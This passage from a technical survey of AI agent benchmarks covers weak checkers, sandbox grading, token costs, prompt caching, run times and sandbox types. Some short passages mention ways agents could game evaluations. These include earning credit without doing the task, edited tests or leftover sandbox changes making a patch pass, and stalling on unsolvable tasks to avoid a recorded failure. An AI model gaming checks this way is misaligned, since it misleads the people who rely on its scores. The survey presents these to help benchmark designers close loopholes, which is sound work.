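
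Zhang and colleagues tested checkers by giving them deliberately flawed work. On DeepSWE, they removed one block of changes at a time from each gold patch. For 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still got full marks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, they damaged the output of the reference solutions, and for 6 of 33 tasks, a result that broke a stated requirement still passed the tests.

They also tested 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. On 33 of them, the checker caught only about half of the near-misses, such as a solution with one step missing. On another 24, the right response leaves the database unchanged, so comparing databases can't tell a correct conversation from no conversation. An agent that did nothing got full marks on 23 of those 24.

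SWE-bench Verified did better in a similar check on a sample of 140 tasks, where its tests rejected nearly every gold patch with a line missing. This is consistent with *SWE-ABS*, because tests written for the gold patch are good at catching damage to it but may be much worse at catching a different wrong solution.

These experiments show which errors a checker would accept but don't measure how often agents make them. Agents can also earn credit without doing the task at all, and benchmark designers audit their checkers for loopholes that allow this.

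### Grading code in a fresh sandbox

By the time a coding agent stops, it may have installed packages, changed settings, edited tests and left programs running. If the harness ran the tests in the same sandbox, the agent's patch might pass only because of something that isn't in the patch. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon avoids this when it trains coding agents. The training system extracts the agent's changes as a patch and grades it with the official tests in a second sandbox started from the same image.

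Resetting a used sandbox with Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, can leave behind changes that make later gradings wrong. Yan and colleagues deliberately left files and settings in reused sandboxes, then reset the sandboxes with Git. Of 787 gradings, 64 gave the wrong result, including all 60 that followed the planted changes. No gradings were wrong when the system also compared each sandbox with a record of its original state and repaired or replaced it.

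This method works because the benchmark scores only the agent's patch. It doesn't suit Terminal-Bench, which scores the state in which the agent leaves the container.

Even a fresh sandbox can produce the wrong verdict if its settings are wrong. Yan and colleagues graded the gold patches for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks under 16 combinations of settings, including processor limits, memory, network access and time zone. Fifteen patches passed under some combinations and failed under others. Eleven of them failed when the sandbox had no internet access, and processor limits affected the other four. An agent could therefore have written a correct fix for any of these 15 tasks and still failed.

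Amazon's team therefore runs a preflight check on each task before training, using the settings planned for the job. The gold patch must pass the tests twice, and an empty patch, which changes nothing, must fail them twice. A failing gold patch points to a problem with the environment or the tests. If the empty patch passes, the tests can't detect whether the bug is fixed. Two Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified, django-7530 and django-10097, failed the check because the empty patch passed.

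The check takes only 0.06 to 0.14 hours of sandbox time per task, or 30 to 70 hours for a benchmark of 500 tasks, and many tasks can run at once. It covers only the two extremes, so a task can pass and still accept a half-finished patch, which is why Zhang and colleagues added near-misses. The check also uses stored patches, so it can't reveal a fault in how the harness extracts an agent's changes. Yan and colleagues tested that step by running a short training job with real agents, and all 640 patches applied without an error.

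## Why tokens and money grow with the length of a rollout

Producing a rollout usually costs much more than checking it. The scaffold normally resends the growing history at every step, and the model provider charges for all of it as input. Later steps therefore cost more than earlier ones, and a rollout with ten times as many steps can cost far more than ten times as much.

### How the input adds up

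Suppose every prompt starts with the same B tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and task. Each step then adds d tokens to the history, which are the model's reply and the result of its action. The first prompt has B tokens, the second has B + d, and the prompt at step t has B + (t−1)d. Over T steps, the model reads:

total input = T·B + d·T(T−1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps. The second grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a long rollout almost quadruples the input.

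With B = 5,000 and d = 1,500, the second term exceeds the first from step 8 onward. A 30-step rollout, about the average length for the original OSWorld, uses about 0.8 million input tokens. A 300-step rollout uses about 68.8 million, roughly 86 times as many, and its last prompt alone has 453,500 tokens.

Some steps add much more to the cost than others. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, four times per task, in a scaffold that re-sent the full history. In one rollout, the cost of rereading old text rose steadily, with spikes whenever the agent opened a file or ran tests. Most of a coding agent's tokens go to reading and exploring the code. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) attributes 76.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's tokens in a simple scaffold to steps that read files and 11.8% to steps that edit them.

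Bai and colleagues found that fixing a bug this way took about 3,500 times as many tokens as answering a single question about code, and 1,200 times as many as a chat about a coding problem.

### What prompt caching saves

When a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token. The company running the model can store these results and reuse them if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. This is called prompt caching, and it suits agents because each prompt is usually the previous one with a little added at the end. *Silent and Costly* (2026) puts the price of cached tokens at roughly a tenth of the normal input price.

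The 30-step rollout reads 48,500 new tokens and 754,000 cached ones, which at that price cost as much as about 120,000 full-price tokens. The 300-step rollout's input costs as much as 7.3 million. Caching saves 85% of the input cost for the shorter rollout and 89% for the longer one, but the longer one's input still costs 59 times as much. As *FlowPlan* (2026) points out, caching makes repeated text cheaper without reducing the number of tokens processed.

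Prices for a real model show where the money goes. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.8 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Anthropic normally charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and a tenth of the input price to read it back. If the model writes 500 of the 1,500 tokens that each step adds, the two rollouts cost:

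| | 30 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.30 | $3 |
| Cached input | $0.38 | $34 |
| Output | $0.38 | $4 |
| Total | $1.06 | $41 |

New input and output grow about tenfold, in line with the number of steps, while cached input grows about ninetyfold and comes to make up more than four-fifths of the bill. Bai and colleagues observed the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5's rollouts. Rereading cached text was the largest expense in every phase, although each output token cost many times more than a cached one.

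These savings depend on an exact match from the first token onward. If the scaffold puts the current time at the top of the prompt, every prompt differs from the last one and nothing after that point can come from the cache. Changing the list of available tools partway through can have the same effect. Caches also expire after five minutes to 24 hours. If the cache lasts five minutes and the agent starts a ten-minute build at step 199, the model has to process about 300,000 tokens of old text from scratch at step 200.

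In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured how much caching saved for agents that answer research questions by searching the web, using 40 sessions per model and setting. The setting they judged best for each model cut costs by 41% to 80%, less than the 85% or more in the example. Caching only the fixed instructions saved about as much as caching the whole conversation. This probably doesn't apply to long rollouts, because the study used 10,000 tokens of instructions with comparatively short histories. In the 300-step example, the fixed prompt makes up only 2% of the input.

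### Dropping or summarizing old steps

A scaffold can also send less history. The original WebArena scaffold sent only the current page and the agent's previous action, so its total input grew in proportion to the number of steps. Keeping the last 20 steps is less drastic. In the example, this would limit each prompt to 35,000 tokens and cut the total input of the 300-step rollout from 68.8 million tokens to 10.2 million.

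With caching, however, dropping the oldest steps would cost more than keeping everything. Each time the scaffold drops a step, the text right after the fixed instructions changes, so the cache covers only the instructions and the model has to process the other 30,000 tokens again at full price.

Summarizing the history at intervals avoids most of this problem. If the model replaces the history with a 3,000-token summary after every 50 steps, each further block of 50 steps adds about 2.3 million input tokens, however long the rollout has already lasted. Total input therefore grows almost linearly. The cache works normally between summaries because the prompt only gets longer.

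| History sent in a 300-step rollout | Tokens read | Cost in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, no caching | 68.8 million | 68.8 million |
| Everything, with caching | 68.8 million | 7.3 million |
| Last 20 steps, with caching | 10.2 million | 8.6 million |
| Summary every 50 steps, with caching | 13.7 million | 1.8 million |

A summary can leave out something the agent needs later, such as an account code or the wording of a rule that seemed unimportant when the model wrote the summary. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents forgot details from early in a task when they kept them only in compressed form. In the expense-claim task, for example, agents lost precise reimbursement details as they moved between applications.

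An agent that notices missing information can take extra steps to retrieve it. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took more turns to work out what was missing and reread it.

### Screenshots, reasoning and batched tool calls

The number of tokens a step adds depends partly on what the agent observes. A screenshot typically counts as a thousand tokens or more, depending on its size and the model. A web page sent as text can be much longer. The BrowserGym observations described earlier, which combine several formats, often exceed 20,000 tokens. If a scaffold kept them all, the model would read about 8.9 million tokens over a 30-step rollout, 11 times as many as in the example. By step 54, the prompt would exceed the 1.05-million-token limit of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Developers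 of browser and desktop agents therefore have a strong reason to make their scaffolds discard old pages and images, even if this makes caching somewhat less effective.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which adds tokens that companies charge for as output, the most expensive kind. At their highest settings on *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 2,200 tokens per step and GPT-5.5 wrote about 390. If the scaffold keeps the reasoning in the history, the model processes it again at every later step.

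Batching, or making several tool calls per step, reduces the number of times the model reads the history. If each step still added the same amount of text, halving the number of steps would cut the total input by nearly three-quarters. The savings on *OSWorld 2.0* were far smaller. With batching, Opus 4.8 took slightly more than half as many steps, but its cost fell only from about $76 to $72 per task. Opus 4.7 halved its steps and saved about $2. Both models made far more tool calls in total when they could batch them.

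A run can cost more even when it takes fewer steps. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) describes tests on SWE-bench Verified tasks whose code had been rewritten without changing what it does. In one scaffold, Claude Opus took about 20% fewer steps on the rewritten versions, but it typically wrote about twice as many tokens per step, and the total cost rose by 4%.

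### The bill for OSWorld 2.0

The launch tests of *OSWorld 2.0* were limited to 500 steps, and most models ran at their highest reasoning setting. The table shows the approximate cost of seven configurations. The cost of a full pass is the cost per task multiplied by 108, the number of tasks in the benchmark.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Cost of a full pass | Output tokens per task |
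|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | $72.4 | $7,800 | 224,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one call per step | 18.5% | $76.1 | $8,200 | 259,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | $33.6 | $3,600 | 150,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one call per step | 13.9% | $35.8 | $3,900 | 150,500 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | $25.5 | $2,800 | 37,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one call per step | 8.3% | $22.3 | $2,400 | 185,900 |
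| MiniMax M3, one call per step | 4.6% | $2.4 | $260 | 70,800 |

Output tokens account for little of this cost. At $25 per million, Opus 4.8's 224,000 output tokens cost $5.60, which leaves about $67 for input. At the full input price of $5 per million, $67 would buy 13 million tokens, for an average prompt of about 130,000 tokens. At the cached price it would buy 134 million, but the average prompt would then be 1.3 million tokens, more than even GPT-6 Astra accepts. So either caching covered only part of the input or the cost estimates leave out the discount. A scaffold that made full use of caching might run the same tasks for much less.

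Each extra percentage point took more tokens at higher scores. GPT-5.5 scored 13.0% on binary completion and wrote about 2,900 output tokens for each point. Opus 4.7 scored 18.2%, using about 22,000 more tokens per task for each point it gained over GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 scored 20.6%, using about 31,000 more tokens per task for each point it gained over Opus 4.7. The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is rough because different companies divide text into tokens differently.

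GPT-5.5 loses its advantage when the comparison is in dollars. Each finished task cost about $196 with GPT-5.5, $185 with Opus 4.7 and $351 with Opus 4.8 (cost per task divided by completion rate). Opus 4.8 finished two or three more tasks than Opus 4.7 but cost $4,200 more per pass, and repeated runs might show that some of its lead was luck. MiniMax M3 was the cheapest at about $52 per finished task, but it finished only about five, probably among the easiest. Cost per finished task is therefore a fair comparison only between agents with similar scores.

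### Whether more tokens raise the score

A year earlier, Kapoor and colleagues ran a much broader set of tests for less than $2 per rollout. Their Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The cheapest benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, averaged $13 per evaluation. Online Mind2Web, which uses live websites, averaged more than $450. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on it because they expected its evaluation to cost about $20,000.

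Spending more money often didn't improve results. The most expensive run was among the best available for its price on only one of the nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 in one scaffold cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in another cost $171, but their scores differed by two percentage points.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared low or no reasoning with high reasoning in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. More reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of them. They describe this in the abstract as reduced accuracy in most runs, which is too strong because the 21 include ties. The high setting for the Claude models also allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, which is little by current standards. Opus 4.8 reached its best *OSWorld 2.0* score at its highest reasoning setting, so the older result is better read as a reason to test whether extra reasoning helps than as evidence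 that it generally doesn't.

Bai and colleagues compared an agent's four attempts at the same task. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest, then leveled off. In the expensive attempts, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. This suggests that a very long rollout is often a sign that the agent has gone wrong. It doesn't prove that the extra tokens were wasted, since such an agent will both work longer and fail more often.

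Failure itself adds to the cost of a run. Bai and colleagues compared 230 tasks that all eight models solved with 100 that none of them solved. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens per task on the unsolved tasks than on the solved ones, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than 0.5 million more. Agents that can't tell when they are stuck keep trying, so a hard benchmark costs more to run partly because agents fail most of its tasks.

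The cost of a run is also hard to predict. On average, the most expensive of an agent's four attempts at a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. Experts' estimates of how long a task would take a person were only a weak guide to its cost. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to forecast their own token usage after looking at the repository, the forecasts were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual usage was at most 0.39, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

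### Billions of tokens on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench's maintainers report that Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion tokens in its leaderboard run on version 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion. The benchmark has 66 tasks, but these totals cover more than one attempt at each. Every score on Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench leaderboard matches a whole number of successes out of 330, which fits five attempts per task. The charts for Terminal-Bench 3.0 likewise show up to 370 attempts per model on 74 tasks.

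On that basis, Opus 5 used about 20 million tokens per rollout and Sonnet 5 about 65 million, close to the 68.8 million in the 300-step example. Sonnet 5's run cost about $9,600, or 44 cents per million tokens, so most of its input must have come from the cache. Sonnet 5 solved 12.4% of its attempts, while Opus 5 solved 53.9% and cost less, at about $6,100.

Sonnet 5's single run also used more than eight times the 2.5 billion tokens that Kapoor and colleagues logged for all 21,730 of their rollouts, although cached tokens may be counted differently in the two totals.

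### Why cheaper tokens don't make benchmarks cheaper

Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens in September 2025. Opus 4.8 cost $5, and Anthropic's discount for Opus 5.5 implies a price of $4. At that rate, a fixed set of tasks would become much cheaper to run if newer models used the same number of tokens. But benchmark designers replace tasks with longer ones as agents master them.

If rollouts become twice as long while the price per token halves, rereading the history still costs roughly twice as much, because it takes four times as many tokens. Costs can rise sharply even for the same model. Vals AI lists the average cost of Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 as $0.88 per test. On version 4.0, the model's run cost $6,500, or about $20 per attempt, which is more than 20 times as much. Harder tasks explain only part of the increase, because the scaffolds differed and the newer run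 used the highest reasoning setting.

The same contrast appears between benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026, one pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935 with three leading models, or less than $2 per task. *OSWorld 2.0* has about a fifth as many tasks, but one pass with Opus 4.8 cost more than eight times as much as any of those three.

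The prices of the strongest models do not always fall. GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in September 2025. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 for input and $50 for output.

The list price has also become a poor guide to the cost of a long rollout. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both charge $10 per million ordinary input tokens, but for cached tokens Astra charges $1 and Fable 5.1 charges $0.25. OpenAI also doubles Astra's input prices for any prompt above 272,000 tokens, which the 300-step example reaches at step 180. Including the charge for caching new text, the input for that rollout would cost about $120 with Astra. It would cost about $23 with Fable 5.1, assuming no surcharge for long prompts.

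Some discounts for accepting slower responses suit exam questions better than agents. For GPT-6.2 Astra and several other models, OpenAI takes 30% off background requests if it can have up to two hours to complete them, and 40% off if it can have up to eight. A thousand exam questions can wait at the same time, but an agent can't send its next request until it has the answer to the last one. In the worst case, a 100-step rollout with two-hour waits would last more than eight days.

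The cost of reaching a given score is falling quickly. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 44.5% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in a run that cost $7,300. GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September, scored 58.2% for about $600. GPT-6 Astra got the same score as GPT-6.1 Sol with about the same number of tokens but cost $3,300, so the difference between those two is almost entirely due to the price per token. GPT-6.1 Sol also used less than a third as many tokens as its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, and scored almost nine points higher.

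Researchers testing the newest models rarely benefit in full, because they run the strongest models on tasks that those models can't yet do reliably. In late November 2026, the best score on Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page was 67.2%, for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Terminal-Bench's maintainers also remove tasks that have become too easy, which tends to leave the ones agents work on longest.

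Published costs are hard to compare because some include cached tokens or failed attempts and others don't, and because testing on a subset of tasks can reduce them. Shi and colleagues point out that a team developing an agent may run a benchmark dozens of times as it adjusts the prompts, scaffold and model. Two dozen passes through *OSWorld 2.0* with the best agent from the launch tests would cost nearly $190,000.

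## How long a run takes and what parallel running changes

A rollout also takes time that doesn't appear on the token bill, for example while the harness prepares the environment, a program opens or a test suite runs. The total is:

elapsed time = start + Σ (model response + tool calls + wait for the interface) + check

The start and the check happen once, while the part in brackets repeats at every step, so it takes up most of the time in a long rollout. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) ran a fixed series of 150 coding actions, without a model, on four kinds of host, from a single container to a cloud virtual machine. The time to start varied by a factor of up to 110, but the series took 23.4 seconds on the fastest host and 42.5 on the slowest, a small difference in a 15-minute rollout. The researchers work for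 Daytona, which provides hosted sandboxes.

### Where the time goes

Du and colleagues timed 3,699 coding rollouts that their system ran to train a model. The second-to-last column gives the time that 1% of rollouts exceeded.

| Stage | Mean | Median | Slowest 1% took over | Share of mean total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox setup | 22 s | 8 s | 275 s | 2.3% |
| Agent setup | 4 s | 4 s | 8 s | 0.5% |
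| Model responses and tool calls | 841 s | 708 s | 2,801 s | 91.3% |
| Check | 36 s | 4 s | 929 s | 3.9% |
| Other, such as scheduling and cleanup | 20 s | 8 s | 966 s | 2.2% |
| Whole rollout | 920 s | 770 s | 3,189 s | 100% |

These figures don't separate the model's time from the tools' time. Yan and colleagues separated the two for a sample of Amazon's training runs and found that sandboxes spent 74–91% of their time waiting for the model's next action. A sandbox that exists for 15 minutes is therefore busy for at most four minutes, but its memory and processors stay reserved throughout. In a separate sample, 198 sandboxes used an average of 10.5% of their reserved processor capacity, so fitting many idle sandboxes onto one machine looks attractive.

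Other studies of coding agents mostly agree that the model takes the largest share of run time, but they differ on the tools' share. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) puts the model's share at 71–98% across its benchmarks, with tools reaching about 18% on SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports 13–48% for tools, and the top figure comes from one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2. Some spread is inevitable because a one-minute test suite takes up a larger part of the rollout when the model is fast.

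*AgentCgroup* (2026) fits the other results once startup time is excluded, since tools took 20% of the remaining time with one model and 35% with another. The paper attributes only 40–45% of the total time to the model and 31–48% to starting the container and the agent. Startup was probably slow because of how the researchers had set up their containers, and a harness that keeps its images ready can avoid much of the delay.

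Early agents were extremely slow on desktop tasks. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two of them, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 OSWorld tasks. Agent S2 spent 53% of its time planning the next action and 34% on a model call that reviewed the previous one. GTA1 spent 75% on planning and 23% on choosing between several plans. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions accounted for 3% and 1%. Agent S2 needed 50 steps and more than 40 minutes for one task, creating a user account with restricted access.

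Later steps took up to three times as long as early ones, because the model had a longer history to read. Prompt caching reduces this delay as well as the cost.

In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with current models. GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, averaged 89.5 seconds per task on 50 OSWorld tasks, excluding setup and scoring. The agent accounted for 75.7 seconds and the environment for 13.8, or 15%. The environment's share seems to have grown as models have become faster and taken fewer steps, although the two studies may divide the time differently.

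### The pause after each action

Much of the environment's time is a deliberate pause. A click in OSWorld takes about 2.5 seconds from the command to the next screenshot, and the harness spends two of those seconds waiting for the program to respond.

The three-second pauses in *OSWorld 2.0*, which add about 16 minutes to Claude Opus 4.7's average rollout, come to more than a day over the whole benchmark:

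318 actions × 3 s × 108 tasks = about 29 hours

That delay assumes the tasks run one after another, and it excludes the time the model spends on its replies. Claude Opus 4.8 needed only 190 actions per task when it made one call at a time, which would cut the total to about 17 hours. Agents also choose to wait, and these waits made up 13.9% of all their actions in the launch tests.

Removing the pause before each screenshot doesn't necessarily make a run faster. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection that returns a screenshot within 30 milliseconds of an action. It reduced the environment's processing time from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but GPT-6 Astra's total time rose from 89.5 seconds to 99.0 because the screenshots now arrived before the programs had reacted. In one case the agent opened the "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it yet, and took 5.8 seconds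 to ask for another. Waiting a tenth of a second would have been enough, but current models are bad at choosing such short waits, probably because they learned to use slower desktops.

The right pause also depends on the machine. When XLANG Lab moved OSWorld to the cloud, it had to adjust the delays for different machine sizes. At first LibreOffice could take a minute to open because the new machine was still fetching its disk contents.

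### Why steps have to wait for each other

An agent can't choose its tenth action until it has seen the result of the ninth. If a test fails, for example, the error message determines which file the agent opens next. The harness can run several tool calls at once only if the model requests them in the same step.

Running tool calls in parallel saves coding agents very little time. In *TomasuLLM*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 212 rollouts on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming tasks. The average rollout had 242 steps and spent 9,315 seconds, or more than two and a half hours, running tools. Running calls in parallel saved 54 seconds. Fewer than 10% of steps contained more than one call.

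Yu and colleagues try to get around this by predicting the agent's next call. While a tool is running, a second model makes the prediction, and the system runs the predicted call in a private copy of the files. If the agent then makes the same call, and nothing the call depended on has changed, it gets the stored result immediately. Otherwise the system discards the copy and runs the call normally. The system never predicts file edits, because their content depends on what the agent has just read.

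This made rollouts 1.31 times as fast on a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 1.35 times as fast on Terminal-Bench 2.0, cutting elapsed time by about a quarter. However, wrong guesses waste computing power, and the agent still makes its own decisions one at a time.

A simpler way to shorten a run is to take fewer steps. On a desktop, a model can request several actions in one reply. The actions still run in sequence, but the model has to reply only once. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, to one action per reply, its score stayed at 91.6% and its average time rose from 127 seconds to 183.

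More reasoning can also save time if it prevents useless steps. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at low reasoning effort and 268 at medium, even though it generated more than twice as many tokens at medium. At the low setting it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as entering spreadsheet text through key combinations. On the same tasks, the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at both settings but took twice as long at medium.

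### Running many rollouts at once

Rollouts don't depend on each other as long as each has its own environment, so a harness can run several at once, or all of them if it has enough machines.

XLANG Lab originally ran OSWorld's virtual machines on researchers' own computers. It later ran 8 to 16 at a time on one server, but a full evaluation could still take more than ten hours. Running Windows Agent Arena, a similar benchmark for Microsoft Windows, on many rented cloud machines had cut its evaluation time from more than ten hours to 20 minutes. XLANG Lab copied this approach in 2025, and with up to 50 environments running at once, OSWorld evaluations also finished in minutes.

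The total work stays the same. If the rollouts last W hours in total, the longest lasts L hours and there are m machines, then:

elapsed time ≥ the larger of W/m and L

Kimi K3 at its highest reasoning setting averaged about 80 minutes per task when Aggarwal and colleagues tested it on 52 *OSWorld 2.0* tasks. At that rate, running all 108 tasks one after another would take 145 hours, or six days. Fifty machines running in parallel could finish in about three hours at best, but the total machine time and the number of tokens processed would stay the same. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort averaged 14 minutes per task, so it could complete all 108 in about a day without parallel running.

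Beyond a certain point, adding machines doesn't shorten an evaluation, because it can't finish before its slowest rollout does. Suppose a benchmark has 100 rollouts of ten minutes and one of two hours, and the harness has 20 machines. The evaluation takes 170 minutes if the long rollout starts last, but only 120 if it starts first, which is the minimum with any number of machines. A harness that has timings from earlier runs can use them to start the long tasks first.

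The harness should also start a new rollout as soon as any machine is free. Du and colleagues analyzed a job that instead waited for every rollout in a batch to finish before starting the next. The slowest 10% of rollouts accounted for 24.5% of the total working time. The job stalled 31 times at the end of a batch, for a median of 39 minutes and once for more than two hours.

The model can become the bottleneck too. According to *JS²* (2026), agents that share a model server spend most of their model time generating text when few are running and waiting in a queue when many are. Companies that sell access to models also usually limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute. The 300-step rollout in the previous section uses 68.8 million input tokens. If it lasts an hour, it uses more than a million a minute, so a limit of 10 million would allow only eight such rollouts at full speed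 if cached tokens count toward the limit. With 50 machines, most would then be idle even more than usual.

Sandbox providers also have rate limits. Yan and colleagues at Amazon first used a hosted service that by default accepted up to 30 requests per second to stop sandboxes. When many rollouts ended together during training, the team saw about 117 stop requests per second, including retries, and some rollouts timed out.

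### Time limits and slow agents

Since one slow rollout can delay a whole evaluation, most harnesses set a time limit. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours per attempt on every task. Its maintainers first ran the tasks with far more time and computing power than the tasks seemed to need, then picked limits that did not affect the scores. The strongest models now rarely or never run out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5, whose running times vary widely, sometimes does.

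If a single attempt uses the full eight-hour limit, the evaluation takes at least eight hours, however many machines are available. Five attempts at each of the 66 tasks could in theory take 2,640 machine-hours, though actual runs should take far less.

A tight time limit changes what the benchmark measures. An agent that would have solved the task in 70 minutes fails if the limit is 60, and it may fail only because the model's servers were busy. Buchanan and colleagues blamed time limits for the large gap they found between two scaffolds on Terminal-Bench. Speed matters to people who use agents, but readers can judge it better from a reported running time than from a lower score.

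Keeping a machine running for a slow agent is also fairly cheap. Yan and colleagues estimated that sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs (the processors that train and run the model) in three of Amazon's training campaigns. Evaluations have a different mix of costs, but the model is usually the larger expense there too. Waiting for a long build costs little, but an agent that is stuck and keeps sending requests costs much more.

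A harness could therefore try to stop the stuck agents and leave the slow ones alone. Abhyankar and colleagues describe a run in which GTA1 tried to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. The agent used all 100 of its steps and spent 72 of them in loops, repeating nearly the same action. One loop lasted 27 minutes and cost $8.47. To detect loops, the researchers compared consecutive steps for similar plans, similar actions, clicks within 50 pixels of each other and almost identical screenshots, and counted two matches out of four as a repeat.

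Such loops took up 66% of the steps in failed rollouts of more than 50 steps. But GTA1 escaped from 54% of its loops, so a harness that stopped it at the first sign of a loop would often stop it too early. The researchers looked only at failed rollouts. A similar count for successful ones would be needed to show how many solved tasks such a rule would lose.

A single time limit for the whole rollout can also be unfair, because a slow check could fail an agent that had already finished its work. In the timings from Du and colleagues, the typical check took four seconds, but one in a hundred took more than 15 minutes. They therefore set separate limits for setup, the agent's work and the check. They also exclude rollouts from the training data if they time out or their sandbox fails to start. A benchmark can reasonably rerun a task when the sandbox failed, but if it dropped every timeout, an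 agent could raise its score by being slow on the tasks it can't solve.

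## What it takes to host one environment

The memory and disk space a sandbox needs depend on its type and on what it can share with other sandboxes on the same machine.

### Containers, microVMs and full virtual machines

A container doesn't boot its own operating system, so it starts quickly and needs little memory beyond what its programs use. But because containers share the host's kernel, a kernel bug affects every container on the host (*Tracekit Box*, 2026).

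An agent can trigger a kernel bug by accident. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests agents. One agent there ran a text search over every file on the system, including special files that expose kernel data, and reading one of those special files crashed the kernel. DeepSeek runs its containers inside larger virtual machines, which should confine such a crash to one virtual machine.

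A full virtual machine can run Windows or Android on a Linux host, but it has to boot that system and keep it in memory. A microVM also has its own kernel but simulates far fewer devices. According to *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026), Amazon's Firecracker microVM software keeps the network and disk devices but leaves out USB and graphics hardware. A Firecracker microVM boots in a few tenths of a second.

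The table combines these differences with the uses that DeepSeek lists for each type.

| | Container | MicroVM | Full virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Fastest, nothing to boot | Fast, boots a small system | Slowest, boots a complete system |
| Extra memory | Low | Medium | High |
| Isolation | Shares the host's kernel | Own kernel | Own kernel |
| Software | Most Linux programs | Linux programs, including some that fail in containers | Complete systems such as Windows and Android |
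| DeepSeek's uses | Repository tasks, tool use | Security tasks, computer use | Commercial operating systems, graphics |

Containers suit repository tasks because most projects need only ordinary Linux software. They also suit WebArena's sites, which the agent reaches through a browser without running its own code on them.

Desktop tasks usually need a full virtual machine. DeepSeek lists computer use under microVMs but uses full virtual machines for tasks that need a graphical interface. The choice probably depends on the desktop, since a simple Linux desktop can draw its screen without graphics hardware. OSWorld first used the commercial program VMware. XLANG Lab later added QEMU, an open-source alternative that runs inside a container. The container makes the virtual machine easier to install and start, but the agent still works in a complete operating system.

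The wrong type of sandbox can make a task fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. The AI company Reflection at first ran all its tasks in gVisor, which protects the host by handling containers' requests to the kernel in a separate program. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that gVisor didn't reproduce Linux closely enough for a growing number of tasks, including some from important outside benchmarks. Reflection moved those tasks to microVMs.

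Amazon stayed with ordinary containers for training its coding agents. MicroVMs would have had to run either directly on physical machines or inside other virtual machines. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their containers may not stop a malicious program from attacking neighboring containers.

### Why repository tasks need so many images

One Django task in SWE-bench dates from 2015 and needs Python 3.5, while later tasks need newer versions. Each task also needs the code as it was just before the fix. The simplest way to provide both is to store a separate image for each task.

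A harness could build each environment from a script instead. But most of SWE-bench's scripts don't specify exact package versions, so the same script can produce a different environment a year later, or fail because a package is no longer available. When Epoch AI tried to build images for all 2,294 tasks, four builds failed.

Added up one by one, the original images come to 3,129 GiB (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB). They take up much less space on disk because an image consists of layers, each of which records the files added or changed since the layer below. A machine stores a layer once, however many images use it. SWE-bench has three kinds:

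- a base layer with Ubuntu and general tools;
- an environment layer with the right version of Python and the packages the project needs;
- a task layer with the project's code.

The 850 Django tasks share just 12 environment layers. Counting every shared layer once reduces the total to 684 GiB.

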